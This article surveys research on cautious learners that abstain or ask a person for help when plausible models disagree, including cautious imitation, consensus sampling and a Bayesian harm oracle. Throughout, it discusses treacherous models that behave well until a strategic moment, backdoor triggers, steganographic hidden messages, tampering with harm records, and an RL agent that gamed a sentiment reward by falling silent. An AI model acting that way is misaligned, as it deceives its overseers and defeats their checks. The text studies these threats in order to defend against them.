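Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, recommends the framework for settings where one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. It also notes that guarantees are hard to obtain except for small finite sets of predictors and for linear predictors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) similarly argues for letting the learner consult a supervisor. Most online learning algorithms try every behaviour and keep what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake can be repaired.

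### Arbitrary test inputs

A learner that tolerates a few mistakes can keep much more of its coverage. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let an adversary choose the test inputs freely, but allow the learner to see a whole batch of them, without labels, before deciding which to answer. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
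2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If one exists, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, use h to answer the rest.

The true labelling rule is in the class by assumption, and it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the true rule would be the kind of classifier step 2 looks for, and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs that resemble the training examples. In effect, it builds an ensemble by selecting members for their disagreement, rather than relying on random differences to produce it.

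The learner needs to receive inputs in a batch because an adversary that finds one error can repeat it thousands of times, and a learner that sees inputs one by one cannot detect this. In a batch, the repeats form a large block on which some other consistent classifier disagrees with h.

The guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. d is 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight lines in a plane, so the algorithm can handle the two arcs. With d = 10, a million labelled examples and a million test inputs, the bounds on errors and on rejections of unaltered inputs are each about 2% of the batch. If the new inputs are nothing like the training data, the learner may still reject all of them.

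A two per cent bound allows 20,000 errors in a million inputs, which is no protection against catastrophes. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 10¹⁵ labelled examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) presents an algorithm that makes a similar trade for classes of VC dimension 1. It misclassifies more inputs than a learner that abstains on every disagreement, but makes fewer abstention errors.

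### Unanimity in semantic parsing

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applied the rule to semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary sentences into formal database queries. The system assumes that each word contributes a fixed collection of symbols to the query, but the training data don't show which word contributes which symbol. The system answers only if every word-to-symbol mapping that fits the data gives the same result.

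A system trained on the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa" can work out the query for "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second from the first and adding the third. Every mapping consistent with those three examples must give that answer, even if the system never learns what "of" contributes.

The system compares only two mappings, although infinitely many may fit the data. It picks one that fits, then draws a second at random from a small ball of consistent mappings around it. Because the mappings are linear, there is zero probability that these two agree on an input when other consistent mappings disagree, so checking the two is enough. Neural ensembles have no similar guarantee, because their members are a handful of functions from a class without this linear structure.

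The test used GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions. In 84% of those cases there was only one permissible way to assemble the symbols into a query, so the system produced complete queries for 59% of the questions, all of them correct. The best conventional parser at the time scored 91.1% on both precision and recall, though Khani and colleagues caution that the figures aren't quite comparable because such parsers relied on more feature engineering.

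The proof of perfect precision doesn't cover this result, because the system's assumptions are false for real English. For example, "largest" means one thing before "river" and another before "city". Khani and colleagues handled this by treating pairs of adjacent words as units. They also merged two symbols and discarded training examples that didn't fit. The system answered 59% of 280 questions, or about 165, and made no errors. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The result is encouraging because some of the assumptions were violated, but 165 answers can't show how much violation the method can tolerate.

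### Malicious predictors

Since one correct hypothesis is enough, the unanimity rule should work even if all the others are adversarial. Christiano raised a problem of this kind, in which a prediction algorithm answers 100,000 questions a day by imitating a person who has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable, and the algorithm's errors may be adversarial. The problem is to choose which question the person should answer so that few days are bad.

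Christiano assumes that some acceptable predictor exists and that the algorithm's total loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the right answer, is at most 10 bits worse than that predictor's. On a bad day the algorithm's predictions are at least one bit worse in total, so a question chosen at random reveals on average a hundred-thousandth of a bit. At one such question a day, using up all 10 bits could take a million bad days, or about 2,700 years.

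Christiano thought no strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. Ten bits correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally plausible models, and if each makes a different odd prediction, an answer may rule out only one of them. If the algorithm keeps an explicit list of models, of which at least one in 1,000 is good, the person can limit the bad days to about 1,000 by answering the most contested question each day. He left open what to do when nobody can see which models the algorithm contains.

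A thousand bad days is too many if one could be catastrophic. Christiano was mainly concerned with bad predictions that persist because nobody checks them. He only hoped that the same techniques might later expose dangerous questions before they arose in use.

Asking about the most contested question also lets a malicious predictor do harm by disagreeing on purpose about a bizarre question, so that the system puts it to the person. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* tries to prevent this by having the system answer questions as they arrive, each before it sees the next. If the predictors with good records agree, the system outputs their answer. If they disagree, it asks the person, outputs the person's answer and updates every predictor's score. The person therefore sees only questions that came up naturally.

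With ten predictors, one good and nine malicious, each giving a single definite answer, the system consults the person at most nine times, by the same counting as in the bar example. Under a majority vote, the nine would win every time. But each malicious predictor can still choose when to force its one consultation, and the worst moment for a car might be in the middle of overtaking. As a partial remedy, the post proposes predicting upcoming questions and settling disagreements in advance. It recommends a deliberately weak search for them, since a powerful one could again let the predictors choose what the person sees.

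### Noise and missing hypotheses

All these guarantees fail if the correct hypothesis isn't in the class. Suppose that in the threshold example the inputs between 0.80 and 0.81 are negative. Forty random training examples have a 67% chance of missing that strip, in which case every consistent threshold labels it positive and the unanimous vote is wrong there. The false assumption can be detected only if a training example falls in the strip, because then no threshold fits the data and the version space is empty.

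Wrong labels do similar damage. If the true threshold is 0.45 and someone mislabels an example at 0.44 as positive, the version space shrinks to the thresholds between 0.42 and 0.44, and the learner confidently but wrongly labels 0.445 positive.

One remedy is to enlarge the class. Khani and colleagues showed on artificial data that if the learner keeps every mapping that fits all but a known number of altered symbols, precision stays at 100% while recall falls. The faster linear version of their method fails under this change, because mappings that don't have to fit the data exactly can be adjusted slightly, and they then no longer agree on anything.

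*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) considers classes enlarged to allow a fixed number of exceptions to each rule. If even one exception is allowed, a learner that requires strict unanimity must abstain on every new input until it has seen the exception, because any new input might be it. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule but makes the learner abstain more often, and for rich classes it isn't clear that any size is satisfactory.

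Another remedy is to aim only to match the best hypothesis in the class. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that this is possible in principle under some conditions, with an abstention rate that shrinks as data accumulate. The computation is hard, however, and the learner repeats the best hypothesis's mistakes. The algorithm in *Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers* takes a weighted vote and abstains when the result is close. If the best hypothesis errs on 1% of inputs, the vote is guaranteed only to err on at most about 2%.

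Guarantees weaken more when test inputs are arbitrary. If the best classifier errs on a share η of both training and test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is one in a million, the combined rate can therefore be about one in a thousand. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) proves that strict error limits can force a deterministic learner into maximal ambiguity even when it knows the input distribution exactly.

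If the answers are random, as when a person would answer "yes" 30% of the time, one observation can't refute a hypothesis. Estimating the frequency of a single yes-or-no answer to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 observations by the bound that Li and colleagues use. With 100 fixed predictors, the limit on abstentions rises from 99 to the order of 76,000 for an accuracy of 0.1. Even an accuracy of 0.01 would be too coarse for catastrophes, because a predictor that assigns zero probability to a disaster with a 1% chance of happening would still count as accurate. Li and colleagues left the case where no hypothesis is correct as an open problem. Bayesian imitation, which weights models of a person by their plausibility, doesn't discard a model over one unlucky answer, but it still needs one of the models to be correct.

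## Acting only when all plausible models of a person agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) adapts the unanimity rule to people whose choices are partly random. The learner imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and lets the demonstrator decide when plausible models of that person disagree.

Imitation is harder than classification because the learner's actions affect what it observes next. One mistake can lead it into situations the demonstrator would never have got into. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, which undoes the effects of earlier mistakes. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts and no separate training phase, so the learner acts in a single continuous run and asks for help throughout.

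### How the learner chooses

Each model of the demonstrator gives a probability for every action, given everything that has happened so far. The learner starts with a prior weight on each model. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the chosen action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence. At each step, it does the following:

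1. Rank the models by posterior weight, and keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose four models have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The learner keeps the model with weight 0.09 because its weight exceeds 0.05 × 0.99, which is about 0.05. It leaves out the model with weight 0.01, which would need a weight of at least 0.05. With a smaller α, the learner keeps more models and is more cautious.

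Suppose the learner keeps two models. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the learner takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If both models had given 0.5 and 0.5, the learner would never ask, because the models would agree on the probabilities even though the demonstrator's choice would still be unpredictable.

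As long as the true model is among those kept, the learner's probability of taking any given action unaided is never higher than the demonstrator's. If the learner asks for help with probability θ, the action's total probability, including the times when the demonstrator takes it, is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. In the example, if the 0.7/0.3 model is true, the total probability of B is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. An action that the demonstrator would never take has a total probability of zero, even if every other model predicts it.

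### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume realisability, here meaning that the true model of the demonstrator belongs to a known finite or countable class. The class can be broad enough to contain every program that runs in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. Let w be the prior weight of the true model.

The probability that the learner never drops the true model is at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, that probability is at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general advice on how to estimate w, which developers won't know.

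The theorem on queries concerns θₜ, the probability of asking at step t. If there are K possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

K α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, but it may never stop. A query probability that shrinks as 1/√t would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The bound is also too large to usefully limit queries in any realistic lifetime. With two actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

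Another theorem shows that if a dangerous event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the learner acting, apart from the small chance that the true model drops out of the kept set. The theorem further assumes that an action has the same consequences whether the learner or the demonstrator takes it, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. This assumption would fail if, for example, a client resented advice because it came from a machine.

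The bound on the event's probability falls to zero as the demonstrator's probability of causing it falls to zero, but extremely slowly. In the same example, over 1,000 steps, the bound drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is below roughly one in 10 to the power of seven million. In practice, the theorem therefore covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A model of the agent sets the probability of "yes" for each client and question to 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 models. A client quits if some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own.

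With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked the agent about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Clients made requests on about three-eighths of the steps, and there was nothing to decide on the others, so the learner asked about roughly 4% of requests. It handled the rest cautiously, using the lowest probability that any of the kept models gave to a set of answers. After 1,000 steps in one run, for example, the true model gave one set of answers for the second client a probability of 0.22. The kept models gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the learner used 0.11.

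If the prior was uniform, the theorem's bound for this simulation is around 10⁵⁰, so the learner did far better than the theorem guarantees. But the model class was built to include the true model, and none of the others was malign. A wrong model of the travel agent makes errors on many requests, so evidence against it builds up quickly. A malign model could predict perfectly for years and then make a single, strategically timed error.

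### How many queries a malign model can force

Cohen presented the work online in 2021, before its journal publication, under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the risk that training selects a deceptive model. Cohen claimed that having the learner ask for help when plausible models disagree limits what a deceptive model can achieve. Much of the discussion that followed was about how often the learner would have to ask.

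Christiano replied with an example in which a safe learner has to ask every time. There are N hypotheses about a person, only one of which is correct, and N decisions to make. On one of these decisions, and nobody knows which, all the incorrect hypotheses support the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, every hypothesis supports the correct action except one incorrect hypothesis, which is different each time. So exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the rest on every decision, and the learner can't tell whether that hypothesis is incorrect and the action is good, or the hypothesis is correct and the action is catastrophic.

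If the N hypotheses start with equal weight, the true one has prior weight w = 1/N, so the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w. Christiano pointed out that researchers usually aim for a dependence on log(1/w), which is about 20 when 1/w is a million. For a detailed model of a human, w would be astronomically small. Cohen accepted the example and said that the bound he had proved was even worse. It grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than w.

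Cohen nevertheless thought the example preposterous as a description of real learning. Early on, most wrong models make frequent mistakes. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single query nearly doubles the weight of the correct model, and finding it among N models takes only about log₂ N queries. This fast phase ends when the only wrong models left are treacherous ones, which could predict correctly but deliberately err at different times. Cohen argued that the number of further queries then depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' prior weight to the correct model's, and that this ratio could be far smaller than 1/w.

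Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for two possible actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty. The developers must know in advance a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound ε on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses. The algorithm first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if all surviving hypotheses predict the same action, the algorithm takes that action. Otherwise it asks the person and removes the hypotheses that were wrong.

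A lead of more than ε is enough because removing the malign hypotheses could not reverse it, so the remaining hypotheses would have chosen the same action. Kosoy assumes that their choices are safe.

While the total surviving weight is well above ε, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight is around ε, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. If ε is one in 1,000 and δ is one in 100,000, that is about 110 queries, compared with up to 100,000 under strict unanimity.

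The algorithm needs fewer queries because it can act even when a single hypothesis of small weight disagrees. Its safety now depends on the estimate of ε and on the assumption that non-malign hypotheses make safe choices. Kosoy had doubts about a similar assumption, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settled the question for people who behave deterministically. For people who behave partly at random, he expected the count to grow as (ε/δ)², because a malign model could do harm through small shifts in probability.

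### Whether honest models are simpler than treacherous ones

The dispute then turned to the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, he wouldn't be surprised if the honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Under a prior that halves a model's probability with each extra bit, that difference would be enough to make the method unworkable.

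Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the person would do and also decide when to deviate, so the part that makes the prediction should be shorter than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. Similarly, an intelligent agent might work out a long, detailed model of a person by reasoning, and the agent's description could be shorter than that model.

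Christiano noted that if Cohen is right, using the simplest model that fits the data would already solve the problem. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on inner alignment in case this view was wrong. Neither could estimate ε/δ from data, so how often the method would have to query the person remained a matter of opinion.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would betray people. Cohen thought the models would tend to choose the same few valuable moments, so one query could eliminate many of them. Spreading out their betrayals would wear down the people answering queries, but he thought this would help only other treacherous models. Christiano thought competent models would do better than that. He argued that a developer willing to ask a billion times, facing a billion such models, would lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery was worth.

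Cohen replied that the learner doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because it asks whenever the kept models disagree. If a treacherous model deviates while the honest one is still among them, the only result is a query. This seems right about safety, given the theorem's assumptions, but developers still have to answer the queries. If they tire of answering, they may raise α, and a treacherous model could start deviating only then.

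Evan Hubinger raised the related possibility that the treacherous models all predict correctly until the honest one drops out of the kept set, and then act together. The theorem rules this out with high probability if α is far enough below w, so developers again need to know roughly what w is.

Christiano had two further concerns about using such a method in practice. Efficient learning algorithms probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, whereas Kosoy's algorithm may have to run around ε/δ of them, so each decision in the example above would take a hundred times as much computation. Training has to compare many hypotheses, but they don't normally all have to keep running afterwards.

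The other concern was that waiting for a person may not be safe. If thousands of systems use the same rule, one unfamiliar event could make all the sound ones defer at once. There may then be too few people to take over, while less careful systems keep acting. Kosoy suggested beginning with a single AI project that would research how to organise the world, instead of using human oversight to control trillions of robots. Fewer systems could then stall together, but much would depend on that one project.

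### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The same caution could help to control systems that do more than imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, and if the reward is slightly wrong, the agent may find a harmful way of maximising it. Developers of language models commonly limit this risk by penalising the agent's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy, a model trained to predict human text. The divergence is the average of log(π(a)/β(a)) over the agent's actions, where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the base policy assign to action a. It is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

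Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this penalty fails when the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over its models of the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator would never do X, but a model with 1% of the posterior weight predicts X with certainty. The average then gives X a probability of at least 1%. An agent that does X therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, even though its divergence from the real demonstrator is infinite.

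New situations make this much worse. Any model of the demonstrator can be altered by adding an instruction to maximise reward once some event E has happened. Until E happens, the altered model predicts everything exactly as well as the original, so the data cannot favour the original. The altered model only has a lower prior weight because it is longer. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the altered models together keep at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the weight of the originals. The agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward without restraint for the rest of its life, with a total divergence of about 50 bits, or 35 nats.

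More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL limit therefore hardly rises.

Their remedy is to use the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns it, as the base policy. If the true model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The ratio π(a)/β(a) is therefore at least as large as with the demonstrator as the base policy, so any agent within the KL limit for the imitator is also within it for the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do X, no agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can do X either. The agent avoids whatever the demonstrator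 might never do, whereas under the usual penalty it avoids only what the imitator knows the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues phrase the cautious rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This greater caution may leave the agent with no action that satisfies the limit, so it must be allowed to do nothing and should preferably ask a person. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour also limits how far it can surpass human performance.

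Cohen and colleagues tested the penalty's weakness with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student and served as the base policy. The agent earned a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which another program scored. Its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

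The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once a conversation has become a series of empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them. An agent could therefore use most of its allowance to switch to silence, then stay silent while using little more of it. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

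GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model's teaching over that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of cases, and over that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7%. A limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence.

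The experiment supports part of the argument, that an agent can easily switch a predictive model to a simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the prediction about waiting for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. It also doesn't test the remedy, because nobody knew how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator.

### A Bayesian estimate of harm

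A cautious system could predict whether an action will cause harm instead of predicting what a person would do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a predictor that assesses each action an agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. The predictor keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability of harm.

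Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and under them an action has a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is 7.7%, so a system that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action, which would be a serious mistake if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues prefer to use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. Here that is 60%, so the system would block the action.

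They choose the plausible theories by the same α rule as the imitation learner. If the true theory has prior weight w and α is less than δw, where δ is now an acceptable chance of failure, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any action at any step, even as the kind of data changes. For independent data from a fixed distribution, they prove that it eventually suffices to use the single theory with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm, though the theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes.

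One test of the idea used a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about how much reward each action gives. The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. When α was close to zero, the system blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the system did about as well as one that used the average.

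Since every theory began with a weight of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is close to the values at which the system blocks almost everything. The guarantee therefore had little practical benefit in this game. Even a system that knew the true theory often let the agent die when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action, because 25 such actions bring the total risk to about 93%. The limit on each action needs to be much stricter than the risk that developers will accept over a system's lifetime.

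Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no data can separate them before the first act of tampering. A system that keeps both theories can still block that act, provided tampering counts as harmful under the theory about real harm.

Their guarantee assumes an exact posterior, and a neural network trained to approximate it will make errors that the agent could learn to exploit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) allows for estimation error by setting a conservative threshold. Its safeguard withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by more than this threshold compared with staying silent, which can also be harmful. The paper's theorems bound the probability that training produces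 a predictor whose use, even with this safeguard, raises the log-odds of harm beyond a set limit.

### Approximating the ideal learner

The ideal imitator is intractable for any rich class of models because it has to track the posterior weight of every model, find all those above the α cut-off, and compute each one's prediction at each step. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest training neural networks to sample plausible theories directly, but leave this as an open problem.

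In their imitation paper, Cohen and colleagues describe several simpler learners, developed by other researchers, that ask for help. One predicts its own error from hand-picked features of the data and asks for help when the predicted error is too high. Another hands control to the demonstrator when the imitators in an ensemble disagree enough, and its developers found that this made it more robust. The experiments on these learners all used environments that restart, so they don't show how the methods would perform if a single mistake could not be undone.

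*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a learner that mostly follows an ordinary algorithm and asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations, without using a posterior over models of the person. The paper proves that the share of steps on which the learner asks for help and its average loss of reward both tend to zero, even where mistakes can be permanent. The proof replaces the Bayesian assumption with local generalisation, roughly the assumption that what the learner has learned about one situation carries over to similar ones. A trigger that makes two nearly identical situations require opposite actions would violate this assumption.

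For neural networks, the obvious approximation is to train several and treat them as the plausible models. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy suggested varying the starting weights or adding noise to training. She also proposed training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how hard the two were to train, which resembles the two-label check for linear classifiers.

Hubinger doubted that several runs of the same training process would produce models that differ enough, because large networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If that process favours a treacherous model, every member of the ensemble could be treacherous, and their agreement would not show that an action is safe. In a later paper, Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse them where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong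 argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities.

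## Consensus sampling from several generative models

The cautious imitator compares the probabilities that several models give to each of a few possible actions. Language and image models have far more possible outputs. If a reply contains 100 places where two wordings are equally good, it has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and two sound models would almost never produce the same one. A unanimity rule that required identical outputs would therefore almost always abstain.

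Another way to define agreement is to compare the probabilities that the models assign to the same output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, and a second model can calculate its own probability for that text. If the two probabilities are similar, either model could have produced the text. In a talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai pointed out that people can't make this comparison, because someone who draws a cat can't say how likely they were to draw that exact picture.

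Comparing the probabilities that different models give to an output is most useful for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. Steganography, for example, can hide a secret message in an image so that no efficient examination of the image will reveal it. But a model that hides a message this way gives the image a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

### The algorithm

Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Zamir published their algorithm in November 2025. It takes k models, of which the developers assume that at least s are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The developers don't have to know which models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

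1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and rank these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y is rejected, go back to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

The ratio is 1 if all the models give y the same probability. It is close to 0 if at least s of them would almost never produce y.

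Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and R is 5. The two safe models each assign probability 0.4995 to each of two harmless outputs, a and b, and 0.001 to an unsafe output, u. The third model always outputs u. If the algorithm draws a, the two lowest probabilities the models assign it are 0 and 0.4995, which average 0.24975. The average of all three is 0.333, so the algorithm accepts a with probability 0.24975/0.333 = 0.75. If it draws u, the two lowest probabilities are both 0.001 and the average of all three is 0.334, so it accepts u with probability 0.001/0.334, or about 0.003.

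| Output | Each safe model | Third model | Accepted if drawn | Result after up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 49.95% | 0% | 75% | 48.3% |
| b | 49.95% | 0% | 75% | 48.3% |
| u | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.19% |
| Abstention | – | – | – | 3.1% |

Choosing a model at random and returning whatever it generates would yield u about 33% of the time.

### The guarantee

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one round, the probability of drawing an output y is the average of the probabilities that all k models give it. The acceptance ratio has that same average as its denominator, so the two cancel, and the probability of drawing and accepting y is the average of the s lowest probabilities. This is at most the average probability that the s safest models give y. Summing over all unsafe outputs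 shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that.

In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%, and the actual risk is 0.19%. The bound holds for every prompt and for any set of outputs that people might consider unsafe, so nobody has to define harm in advance or recognise it in an output.

Multiplying the risk by R is acceptable only if the safe models' risk is tiny. Adam Kalai said in the talk that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safety training), and a factor of 10 would then make the guarantee nearly useless. He thought the method was better suited to guarding against steganography and planted security flaws, which an aligned model should produce with only a very small probability. If that probability is one in a billion, ten rounds raise it to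 at most one in 100 million.

The safe models also have to be safe on the same prompt. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models, which could be difficult if separate companies built them. But jailbreaks often work on many models at once, and then the algorithm offers little protection. As with voting, the protection depends largely on how correlated the models' errors are.

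Developers who aren't sure how many models are safe might set s to 1. With a single round, the algorithm then returns each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the cautious imitator does, and abstains where the imitator would ask for help. The risk bound still holds, but one hostile model can block any output by giving it a probability of zero. In the example, the third model gives a and b zero probability, so the algorithm can never return them. It abstains 99.5% of the time and returns u the other 0.5%, so every answer the user receives is unsafe even though the guarantee is satisfied exactly.

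The guarantee limits how often a call to the system produces something unsafe, not the share of delivered answers that are unsafe. That share can be as high as the safe models' average risk divided by Z, the probability that a round produces an accepted output. If Z is one in a million and the safe models' average risk is one in a billion, up to one delivered answer in 1,000 could be unsafe.

### Overlap and abstention

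The algorithm abstains only if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. In the example, Z is 0.5005 and R is 5, so the probability is 0.4995⁵, or about 3.1%.

Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, whatever the third model does. With five rounds, the algorithm then abstains at most 59% of the time, but it may need 44 rounds to bring abstentions below 1%.

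This result requires a majority of the models to be safe. The unsafe models are then too few to fill all s lowest places with zeros, so at least one safe model's probability always counts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can match the algorithm's abstention rate with a lower worst-case risk relative to the safe models. Low overlap is therefore a problem for any method that works from the models' probabilities in this way.

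Small differences in style can leave two models with almost no overlap on a long text. Suppose two models differ only in how often they choose a comma over a dash: one does so 60% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, but only about 4% after 100 independent choices and about two in ten billion after 1,000. Real models may overlap more, because a model that has used commas in the first half of a text is likely to continue with them. If each model picked one style at the start and never changed it, the overlap would stay at 80%. But Kalai and colleagues accept that even harmless language models may have very little overlap, and call this a crucial limitation.

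Models can agree more easily when answers are short and tightly specified. A yes-or-no question, for example, has only two possible outputs. But even short answers vary. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all agreed on 85% of the problems in one mathematics test but on only 33% in a harder one.

Developers could try to increase overlap by design. Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful. The small model then writes the answer, and the large models could check it. Another option is to multiply the acceptance ratio by 2ᴸ, capping the result at 1. This reduces abstentions but also multiplies the risk bound by 2ᴸ. They justify this by arguing that an attacker who doesn't know the safe models' probabilities may do much less damage than the worst case. That may well be true, but relying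 on it gives up the method's main attraction, which is that it doesn't depend on guesses about the attacker.

### The synthetic and image experiments

The first experiment used random 64-bit strings instead of language model output. One safe source produced every string with equal probability, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source was like the first safe source, except that it set m secretly chosen bits to encode a message. Kalai and colleagues varied m from 1 to 16 and R from 1 to 5, with 20,000 trials for each combination.

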